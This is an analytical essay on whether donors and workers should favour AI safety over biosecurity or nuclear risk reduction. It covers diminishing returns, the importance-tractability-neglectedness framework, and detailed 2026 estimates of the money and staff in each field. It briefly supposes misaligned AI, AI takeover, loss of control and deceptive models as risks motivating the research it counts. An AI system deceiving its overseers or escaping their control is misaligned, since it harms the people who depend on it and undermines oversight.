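# Neglectedness, diminishing returns and personal fit in choosing between AI safety and other existential risks

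## The question and the ideas it rests on

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Possible sources include advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. AI safety is technical, policy and field-building work meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, especially engineered ones. Nuclear risk reduction is work to make nuclear war less likely or less deadly, and it excludes building and maintaining weapons.

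Donors and workers who accept that AI may be the largest existential risk still have to decide whether their next dollar or year of work should go to AI safety. The answer depends on more than the size of the risk, because other people have already moved money and careers in response to it, and what a newcomer adds depends on what those people are doing. Much of the explicit reasoning about this choice comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

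### Marginal value and diminishing returns

The marginal value of a field is the good the next dollar or worker would do. Its average value is the total good done so far divided by the total resources spent. The two differ when returns diminish, and returns usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first.

Childhood vaccination is a clear example of diminishing returns. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of the career guide from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that in the 2000s a donor could have saved a life for roughly $300 at 2025 prices by paying to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa. It puts the cheapest life-saving programmes today at around $3,000 per life. Organisations such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have since taken up most of the cheap vaccination work, so a donor who relied on vaccination's average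 record would overestimate what a new donation could achieve.

A returns curve shows how the total good done in a field depends on the total resources in it (R), and marginal value is the slope of that curve. One common formula for the slope is S / R^η. S, the stakes, is a constant that combines a problem's size with how easy it is to make progress on it, and η, the curvature, sets how fast marginal value falls as resources grow. When η = 1, returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that expected benefits often follow roughly this pattern when nobody knows in advance how hard a problem is. But 80,000 Hours says returns can increase inside a single organisation, or in a field with fewer than about 100 people.

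The speed of growth matters as well as the total. Absorptive capacity is how much new money or staff a field can use well in a given period, and a field with decades of useful work ahead of it can still waste a sudden doubling of its budget. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, claims that enlarging AI safety's existing fellowships and research organisations will not be enough to put the coming philanthropic money to good use. If that is right, the current stock of projects is the limit, and a donor who can start a new kind of project will do more good with extra money than one who adds to an existing project.

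### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To compare margins across fields, people in effective altruism usually break marginal value into three factors. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this scheme around 2013, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the movement's main discussion site. Cotton-Barratt gave it an exact form in late 2014:

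- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiply the three and the middle units cancel:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

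The same applies to an extra worker. Worker counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount of work split among several people.

A hypothetical example shows how the factors interact. Problem A is more than three times as important as problem B and starts with twice the resources. Then A's resources quadruple and nothing else changes.

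| | Good done per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | Yearly resources | Increase from an extra $1 million | Good done by that $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the inflow | 500 | 0.02 | $100 million | 1% | 10 |
| A, after the inflow | 500 | 0.02 | $400 million | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| B | 150 | 0.02 | $50 million | 2% | 6 |

A donor should give to A before the inflow and to B afterwards, even though A is just as important as before. The table also shows that if new evidence made A look 2.4 times as important, a donation to A would again do as much good as one to B. Money often enters a field because the problem has come to look worse, so a donor has to weigh the growth in resources against any growth in the estimated stakes.

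Neglectedness ordinarily means how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. The third factor in the formula is narrower and depends on resources alone, because importance already accounts for size. The Thing of Things blog post *Effective Altruism* warns against reading the word as "no one else is working on it", and uses it for the good that one additional person would do. This correction is useful, but the good done by one additional person is the product of all three factors, so a reader who multiplies it by importance will count importance twice.

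The table held tractability fixed while resources quadrupled. This is a substantive assumption, because if each 1% increase in resources always solves the same share of the problem, returns are logarithmic by definition. *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours version of these definitions gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection has some force wherever tractability changes with the size of the field. Better tools or a trained workforce can make a crowded field more productive per dollar than its resources alone would suggest, and a shortage of good projects can make it less productive.

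80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds two cautions relevant to AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. Narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so comparing all of AI safety with one promising area of biosecurity favours biosecurity from the start. Much useful effort is also indirect, as when health ministries build disease surveillance for ordinary outbreaks or AI companies make their products more reliable for commercial reasons. The framework counts only direct effort, and analysts using it should lower the tractability score where others are already doing much of the work.

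The same guide scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It claims reasonable confidence in a comparison only when the scores differ by four points or more, a hundredfold gap. It treats a difference of three points or fewer, roughly thirtyfold or less, as closer to a toss-up.

### The counterweight argument

The argument for looking beyond AI safety runs as follows.

1. Money and people are flowing quickly into AI safety.
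2. Returns there diminish, so the next dollar or worker does less good than earlier ones did.
3. In biosecurity and nuclear risk reduction, marginal value has held steady or risen.
4. People differ in how well they suit each field.
5. So some people should stay in, or move to, work outside AI safety, even if AI is the largest risk.

The first four premises are empirical, but some are easier to check than others. Anyone with patience can test the first by counting grants and staff. The direction of the second has broad support, but its size depends on how sharply returns diminish, which nobody has measured directly for AI safety. Testing the third requires both checking whether resources have left these fields and judging whether good projects remain undone. The fourth varies from person to person. Values affect how important each problem seems, so someone who gives great weight to future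 generations will rank the three problems differently from someone who counts only people alive today.

The argument still lacks an estimate of how far returns to AI safety work have fallen. Diminishing returns alone do not show that biosecurity has overtaken AI safety, because the fall may be smaller than whatever lead AI safety had at the start.

In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025), who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. She still wrote that a number of generalists, meaning people good at operations, analysis and writing, should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Biosecurity looked far more neglected to her, and it had more straightforward work on offer, such as pathogen detection, stockpiling protective equipment and sterilisation technology. Her ranges imply that the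 risk from AI is between 7 and 30 times larger. If the two fields were equally tractable and returns were logarithmic, AI safety would need 7 to 30 times the resources of biosecurity before an extra unit of resources did equal good in each. 80,000 Hours would treat a ratio in that range as a close call. Cotra said that biosecurity was not her speciality and that she was partly deferring to a colleague on the size of the risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher, replied that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology. If he is right, premise 3 fails for anyone whose concern is extinction, however few people work in the field.

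For a specialist, the fourth premise can support the conclusion without the first three. Personal fit is how productive a given person would be in a job, relative to others who might do it. Comparative advantage is being relatively better at one job than another, compared with the other people available. An epidemiologist who would be a mediocre policy analyst at an AI think tank may do more good in biosecurity, even if the marginal AI job is worth more for the typical applicant. Changing field also has a switching cost, which is the output and career capital lost in the move. Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more productive. Donors have no comparable switching cost, and 80,000 Hours points out that personal fit matters less for them because a donation doesn't depend on the donor's skills. So a donor needs premises 1 to 3 to hold by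 a wide margin.

Replaceability and herding also affect how much to infer from an inflow. Replaceability is how much of a person's or donor's contribution someone else would have made anyway. A crowded field often has many people ready to take the next job. Herding is choosing a field because others have chosen it, without independent evidence. If a thousand people each studied the risks and chose AI safety, their choices are evidence that it is a good option. If most of them followed a few early movers, their choices add little evidence to offset the lower marginal value of joining a crowded field.

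### Pointless or merely outweighed

The case for putting AI first comes in two versions. In the first, advanced AI makes other work nearly worthless. In the second, other work keeps its value, but AI work is worth more.

The undercutting version is easy to find in discussions. One example is in the comments on Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), an essay in which the former journalist regrets having dismissed worries about AI in 2015. A commenter wrote that malaria nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. Someone answered that a net lasts only about three years anyway. The next reply made the better point that the usual estimate of a net's benefit assumes the children it saves live full lives, with decades of higher income.

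In July 2025 Clatterbuck and a co-author at the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined this version on the EA Forum and found three arguments for it. The first is that well-behaved superintelligent AI will solve the other problems. They replied that many problems persist for political or cultural reasons that intelligence alone may not overcome, and that the same argument would justify not working on AI safety, since AI might solve that too. The second is that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, will destroy everything that other work protects. They replied that this removes most of the value of other work only if catastrophe is very likely. The third is that AI will change the world so much that present plans will be obsolete, so it is better to wait. They replied that this uncertainty also affects plans for AI work, and that a field loses expertise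 when it pauses.

The second reply is easy to quantify. Preventing a pandemic that would end civilisation is valuable mostly because of the future it preserves. If AI has a probability p of destroying that future anyway, that value is multiplied by 1 − p. Cotra's 20–30% therefore reduces the value of biosecurity by 20–30%, which is small compared with her 7-to-30-fold difference in risk. The discount for AI solving the problem could be larger, because a pandemic defence that AI makes redundant in ten years is useful only for those ten years.

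Commenters objected that the post had answered the wrong claim. One wrote that the main reason to prioritise AI is that it matters so much more, and that this reason stands even if other work is still worthwhile. Clatterbuck and her co-author accepted that they had set this question aside, because comparing whole fields was too large a task for one post, though they doubted that AI always outweighs other work. Another commenter proposed a middle position, that AI cuts the value of other work by perhaps 50–90%. Clatterbuck and her co-author resisted any general discount because AI can also raise the value of other work. For example, restricting the ingredients of biological weapons does only modest good while lack of knowledge stops most attackers. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the bottleneck and the restriction is worth much more. Premise 3 can hold for this reason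 even if funding for biosecurity never changes. These partial changes in value, up or down, act as multipliers on a problem's stakes, so they belong inside the comparison of margins and cannot replace it.

The counterweight argument replies to the outweighing version, which the more careful AI-first writers also defend. In *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) argues that AI could automate most valuable intellectual work and transform society very fast. Qureshi argues that the resulting risks, from loss of control over AI systems to easier access to biological weapons, could be existential, and that work on them is tractable and neglected. Qureshi adds that AI will probably shape every other problem, including how great powers fight and negotiate. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar point to Cotra: AI may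 be the "dominant determinant of the future", and comparing catastrophe percentages leaves out the value of steering a good outcome towards a better one. Cotra conceded that anyone moved by this argument, and suited to the work, has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thought that most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover and ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biosecurity is fairly direct.

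Qureshi's evidence that AI safety is neglected is weaker than the rest of her case when the choice is among existential risks. She compares the number of people working on AI risk with the staff of large environmental and public-health organisations. This shows that AI safety is small beside the world's most familiar causes, but a donor making that choice needs to know how it compares with biosecurity and nuclear risk reduction. She claims only that a well-suited role in AI has a very good chance of being the best option for the person who finds it, not that everyone should drop other work.

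80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) takes nearly the same position. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The organisation held that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involve helping AGI go well, but that some people should still work on other things. It announced that it would do little or no further research into careers outside AI, and accepted that this would make those areas more neglected.

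## How much money and how many people work on AI safety

The counterweight argument starts from the fact that money and people are flowing quickly into AI safety. Coefficient Giving, which employed Ajeya Cotra when it was called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. But a returns curve needs R, the total resources at work in the field, and most published figures don't measure that. Some are unfulfilled pledges, and others cover several years of work or combine AI safety with medical research.

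### Turning headline figures into a total

Estimating how much money and how many people work on AI safety requires first deciding which work counts. A grant to reduce bias in hiring software doesn't, because it doesn't aim to prevent a catastrophe. A grant for pathogen detection belongs to biosecurity, even if the funder made it because AI could help attackers. Each dollar should count toward only one field, so that the same work isn't counted twice when comparing fields.

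Double counting also happens within a field, because the same money can pass through several organisations. A donor may give to Coefficient Giving, which makes a grant to a training programme, which pays a researcher's stipend. Adding up all three payments counts the same money three times. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. That sum covers all causes. Anyone who lists those donors separately and also uses Coefficient Giving's total will count some money twice. The simplest fix is to count each dollar only when it reaches the organisation that does the work.

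Promises, commitments and spending are different quantities. A pledge is a statement of intent. A commitment is an approved grant, which the recipient may spend over several years. Only spending pays for work this year, and so only spending belongs in a yearly R. The last step is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of the work targets catastrophic risk:

$$\text{counted spending per year}=\frac{\text{commitment}}{\text{years covered}}\times\text{weight}$$

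Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is an example of how much the adjustments matter. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a $68 million renewal for it over three years, or about $23 million a year. Epoch publishes benchmarks, data and economic research, which help people who work on catastrophic risk and also many people who don't. At a weight of 0.5, the grant adds about $11 million a year to the field, a sixth of the $68 million. Someone who thinks good forecasting is essential to safety policy could defend a weight of 1. No measurement settles which weight is right, so total spending on the field is better given as a range.

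### Grants already made

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive had written that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later.

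Only part of this money goes to research. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, or 27% and 45% of the totals for those years. Most of the rest presumably went to security and field-building. The published description of the totals doesn't mention policy work, so they may leave out some policy grants.

The largest recent grants also run for several years. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if their goals are bad. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which will take time to spend the money because it still has to hire. If recipients spend each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next, spending in 2026 is half of $351 million plus half of $1 billion, or about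 $675 million. If they spread it over three years, the figure is about $505 million. Either way, the growth since 2024 is large, but R has risen by less than commitments.

The other big institutional promise comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the foundation received a stake worth $130 billion in the company's October 2025 restructuring and committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". In early 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes, but he gave no split. AI resilience covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children, and only model safety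 clearly fits the definition of AI safety. If the $1 billion were divided equally among the four areas, and the AI resilience share equally among its three parts, model safety would get about $83 million. The equal split is only a placeholder, but it shows how far the relevant sum may fall below $1 billion.

Donations from smaller funders are harder to add up. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers to people who want to give large sums to AI safety. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding in the field and has urged others to join. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine is not a disinterested source on AI safety funding.

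### What Anthropic's flotation could add

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported an offer price of $83 a share and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism or have promised large gifts, so the IPO created the largest potential inflow of money to AI safety so far.

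Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund and will match shares that its employees give to charity.

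UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate for the fund, the staff gifts and the company's match. The estimate assumes a share price of about $95 and excludes the founders' pledges.

| Promise | Rough value | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders must choose to give |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 | Anthropic must decide what to support |
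| Employees' pledges | $23 billion at $95 | Employees must follow through |
| Company match | $53 billion at $95 | Employees must give their own shares |

These values move with the stock market. In March 2026, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. Their value tripled when Anthropic went public. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported a low of $73.85 a share on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. The same pledges were worth about $100 billion on the first date and about $165 billion on the second.

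The money will also arrive slowly. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. The founders have some cash sooner because they sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. Staff have already given some shares to charity. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) cites a prospectus footnote showing that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match the shares staff donated in August 2026. Anthropic paid this in October with about 28 million non-voting shares.

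Anthropic matches newer employees' gifts one for one and longer-serving employees' gifts three for one, so that footnote implies that employees themselves gave roughly $0.7 billion to $2 billion. With the match, charities received between $2.7 billion and $4 billion in shares from a single month's gifts, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in the whole year. But employees choose the recipients, and some of the shares may sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that hold money until the donor recommends a grant. So although the footnote is good evidence that Anthropic staff give, a donor can learn almost nothing from it about how much AI safety will get.

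The money will also go to many other causes. KSL describes anti-poverty and animal-welfare charities preparing for it, and cites the US Treasury secretary as saying that at least one founder would give to a children's savings programme. The Public Benefit Fund has a broad purpose too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that Anthropic's own examples are large donations to traditional non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The company has already committed $200 million to research on how AI affects workers. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a company that Anthropic wholly owns, with a ban on political donations and lobbying, which rules out part of what AI policy groups do. Some safety organisations will also refuse the money. METR, which tests AI systems for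 dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives, to protect its impartiality.

TechCrunch's interviews nevertheless suggested that much of the money would go to groups connected with effective altruism and to AI safety research. At $83 a share, the four promises are worth about $250 billion. If Anthropic's donors give all of it over ten years and 1% goes to AI safety, the field would gain $250 million a year. A 5% share would bring $1.25 billion a year, and a 20% share $5 billion. The lowest figure would be a modest addition to Coefficient Giving's budget and the highest would far exceed every other source, so the percentage that goes to AI safety matters far more than the stock price. None of this money belongs in R for 2026, but a worker choosing a ten-year career has good reason to include some of it in R for later years.

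### Governments and companies

Government bodies do some of the most direct work on catastrophic risk. Outsiders estimate that in September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had roughly 75 people working on AI safety, about 50 of them technical, while the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, had about 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation about 10. If each person costs between $300,000 and $1 million a year, including computing and overheads, the three bodies together would spend between $40 million and $135 million a year.

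Estimates of AI safety staff and spending are least complete for companies. One outside estimate puts about 110 AI safety staff at four companies, with 40 at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The Anthropic number covers only interpretability, which is research into how models work internally, so the true total is almost certainly higher. Safety staff at companies also cost a lot. Coefficient Giving says people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. Safety researchers there also use expensive computing, and outsiders can't separate that spending from the company's spending on other research.

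Deciding what to count is even harder. Every AI company pays people to stop its products from insulting customers, leaking data or helping with crime. Much of this work would continue even if nobody at the company believed in existential risk, because customers and regulators demand it. Counting all of it would make AI safety look like a large and well-funded field, but leaving it all out would ignore real protection, since the filters that stop a model from advising ordinary criminals may also stop it from helping someone build a biological weapon.

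A useful test is whether the work would make a catastrophe less likely if AI became much more capable. Research on detecting deception in models passes and gets a weight near 1. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, might get 0.5 because it serves both purposes. Moderating rude language gets close to 0. Under this approach, R depends on whether the work has used up opportunities that a safety donor would otherwise have funded, regardless of why a company does it.

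The 80,000 Hours framework instead adjusts tractability for commercial effort. Either method can work, but a donor who uses both will count the same commercial effort against AI safety twice, and one who uses neither will overestimate the value of the next grant.

### People

Headcounts of the whole field come from listing organisations and estimating how many people at each work on AI safety. This method gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents for September 2025, with 620 in technical research and 489 in governance, policy and advocacy. The organisations came from web searches and Google's Gemini research tool, and the staff estimates from the organisations' websites. A similar estimate for 2022 came to about 400, of whom 300 were technical.

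The jump from 400 to 1,100 probably overstates the true growth. The estimate of non-technical staff rose from 100 to almost 500 in three years, but organisations that already existed in 2022 employ 294 of the 489. Those organisations probably grew, and the earlier estimate probably also missed many of them. For technical staff alone, a curve fitted to the whole series from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of about 21% a year.

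Readers of the 2025 list found both overcounts and undercounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. He added that many academics work on AI safety without using the label, and that the list left out several Chinese groups. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. The list also has two entries for the non-profit Apart Research, one with 10 people and the other with 40. The overcounts are small, but the undercounts could be large because universities and companies employ many more people than the field's dedicated non-profits.

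The number of people working on AI safety would reach roughly 1,330 by late 2026 if it grew by 21%, or 1,540 if it grew by 40%, the average rate between the two estimates. The supply of trained newcomers makes the higher figure believable. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, started with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. MATS reports, as cited by Coefficient Giving, that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in the field. At that rate, two cohorts a year would add about 160 people, or about 15% of the 2025 total.

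The funding and headcount estimates can also be checked against each other. The 2025 list has about 860 people outside governments and companies. If recipients spread Coefficient Giving's commitments over two years, they spent about $260 million of its money in 2025, or $300,000 per person. That is a believable cost for a research non-profit, although universities and other funders pay part of it. At the same cost, the estimated $675 million of spending in 2026 would support about 2,250 people, far more than extrapolation gives. The difference probably comes partly from higher salaries and larger computing budgets, both of which Coefficient Giving says it now encourages, and partly from money that organisations have not managed to spend yet. A donor comparing fields should therefore check both measures, because a field's workforce may grow much more slowly than its funding.

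### Low, middle and high totals

The table below estimates worldwide spending in 2026. For Coefficient Giving, the low case spreads grants over three years and applies a weight of 0.7, the middle case uses two years and a weight of 0.85, and the high case counts the full $1 billion. Other philanthropy is a guess at 10%, 25% or 50% of Coefficient Giving's figure. For the OpenAI Foundation, the cases are zero, the $83 million from an equal split, and a quarter of its $1 billion. The company estimate multiplies the 110 listed staff by one, two or five and assumes $1 million, $1.5 million or $3 million per person.

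| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $350 million | $570 million | $1,000 million |
| Other philanthropy | $35 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $80 million | $250 million |
| Governments | $40 million | $80 million | $135 million |
| AI companies | $110 million | $330 million | $1,650 million |
| **Total spending** | **about $0.5 billion** | **about $1.2 billion** | **about $3.5 billion** |
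| **People (FTEs)** | **1,000** | **1,500** | **3,000** |

For the number of people, the low case reduces the 2025 list's total to account for duplicates and broad institutes, and the middle case extrapolates the list to late 2026. The high case doubles the middle one to allow for academics, Chinese groups and company staff missing from the list. The sevenfold range in the funding estimates comes mostly from company spending, so better evidence about safety budgets at four or five companies would narrow it more than a complete record of grants. A donor who trusts the middle case should still check whether the high case would change their decision.

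Even the high total is small compared with spending on AI itself. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 60 times the middle estimate for the whole safety field. Some of that computing serves customers, so the ratio overstates what Anthropic spends on making its models more capable, but the gap remains large under any reasonable correction.

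Ratios of safety spending to capabilities spending don't measure neglectedness, although people often cite them as proof that AI safety is neglected. Neglectedness depends on the resources already working on the problem, which don't include computing for new models. If spending on safety and on capabilities both grew tenfold, the ratio would stay the same, but an extra safety dollar would be a tenth as large relative to its field. Capabilities spending does matter to the choice, because faster progress can make a catastrophe more likely or leave less time to prevent one. A donor should count those effects in the stakes, S.

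## How much goes to nuclear risk and biosecurity, and which field is now more neglected

Governments' spending on nuclear weapons doesn't count towards nuclear risk reduction, just as AI companies' spending on new models doesn't count towards AI safety. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an advocacy coalition, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed countries spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to Sharing4Good's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. Including that money would make nuclear risk look about a hundred times better funded than AI safety.

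The total excludes spending on arsenals, though defenders of deterrence would object that arsenals prevent war. Some weapons may well do so, but experts on nuclear strategy disagree even about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be a good idea. Ruhl (2023) notes this disagreement in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. If nobody knows whether a weapons programme raises or lowers the risk, a donor can't learn from its budget how much protection it provides. The drawback of excluding weapons budgets is that they also pay for guarding warheads against theft.

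### Private money for nuclear work

Nearly every estimate of private giving on nuclear issues relies on the grant records of the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used them to put the total at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's grants nearer $20 million a year. The two sources probably average over different years, since the foundation's own account, *Nuclear Challenges*, gives $100 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year.

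In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million of grants covering 2021 to 2023. Estimates of what remained differ mainly in how they treat new funders. Ruhl subtracts MacArthur's $15 million, which leaves $32 million, a 32% cut. Toma adds back the roughly $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy expected to give, for a total of $42 million. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, wrote that nuclear security got "perhaps only ~$30m" from philanthropy. This is the most recent figure, but it is so close to Ruhl's that it is probably the same estimate. If so, the best figures available in 2026 are adjusted from grants that foundations made between 2014 and 2020.

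Two later developments suggest the lower end is closer to the truth. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised large gifts to work on catastrophic risks, went bankrupt in late 2022, and Ruhl thinks this significantly shrank the pool of possible nuclear funding. The main new source is also small. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million, with up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. Longview is also a member, so Toma's total already includes some of this money. A middle figure of $35 million a year seems reasonable.

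There is some evidence that good projects go unfunded. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications for the fund's first round and 12 grants totalling $5.44 million. The winners include a plan for crisis channels between nuclear rivals and an open-source estimate of China's nuclear programme. If one in ten of the rejected projects deserved a grant of average size, funding them would have cost about $22 million, well over half of what philanthropies give the field in a year. One in ten is a guess, and some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere.

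### What governments spend on nuclear risk

Governments spend far more than foundations. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads, also runs a non-proliferation programme to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading. The Department of Energy's budget request to Congress, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, lists $2.396 billion for fiscal 2025, $2.367 billion for 2026 and a request of $2.390 billion for 2027. The 2026 amount is nearly 70 times the middle estimate for philanthropy.

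Much of that money has little to do with wars that could threaten civilisation. Some of it replaces medical devices containing radioactive caesium, which terrorists could use in a dirty bomb, and some pays for an emergency team that covers events such as the 2026 World Cup. Other parts matter more for existential risk, including research on detecting secret weapons programmes and a test site for the monitoring equipment that future arms control treaties would need.

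The table weights the main budget lines by a judgment of how much each one reduces the chance or the harm of a large nuclear war. The budget figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request | Weight | Counted for 2026 | Counted for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detection and monitoring | $809 million | $819 million | 0.5 | $404 million | $410 million |
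| Counterterrorism and emergency response | $531 million | $686 million | 0.1 | $53 million | $69 million |
| Security of nuclear and radioactive material | $525 million | $391 million | 0.25 | $131 million | $98 million |
| Removal of weapons-usable material from civilian use | $328 million | $266 million | 0.5 | $164 million | $133 million |
| Arms control, export reviews and support for inspections | $212 million | $214 million | 1 | $212 million | $214 million |

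Before rounding, the counted amounts add up to about $965 million for 2026 and $923 million for the 2027 request. The total budget rises by 1%, but the part relevant to large wars falls by 4%. The fall comes from the request cutting both budget lines for nuclear material and putting most of the new money into counterterrorism, which has the lowest weight. Actual spending may fall less, since NNSA says it will keep using extra material-security money that Congress gave it for 2026. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by July 2026.

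The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are budgeted at about €172 million (roughly $200 million) in *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*. The agency's whole regular budget is €442 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. The agency planned for zero nominal growth, which means a cut after inflation.

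It may not receive even that. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the United States and China are responsible for 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late. The agency's head warned in June that it would not be able to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. In October, Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) described reported American limits on funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies. If the two countries' 45% share applied to safeguards and neither paid, inspectors would lose about $90 million, more than twice what all private donors give to nuclear work. Persuading one government to pay its dues could therefore be worth more to the field than a new foundation.

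Adding safeguards and philanthropy to the counted American money gives about $1.2 billion for 2026. A stricter count, with only half of the arms control line, a fifth of the detection research, a quarter of safeguards and $30 million of philanthropy, gives $350 million. Counting everything gives $2.6 billion. All three figures leave out the Pentagon, the State Department and other countries' own programmes, so the true total is higher.

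### Biosecurity without the rest of public health

Biosecurity spending is harder to define, because a laboratory that detects measles early might also detect an engineered virus. The world spends around $10 trillion a year on health. Counting just 0.1% of that as biosecurity would add $10 billion and make it by far the best funded of the three fields. The test for company safety work applies here too, so a programme counts if it would make an engineered pandemic less likely or less deadly. Stockpiles of protective equipment and methods for detecting unknown pathogens count, but routine hospital care does not.

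Private funding for biosecurity is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight or nine months of 2026. If the 2026 total reaches $200 million and each year's commitments are spent over two years, as in the middle case for AI safety, spending in 2026 would be about $130 million, or $110 million after applying the same weight of 0.85. Other donors might add a quarter of that.

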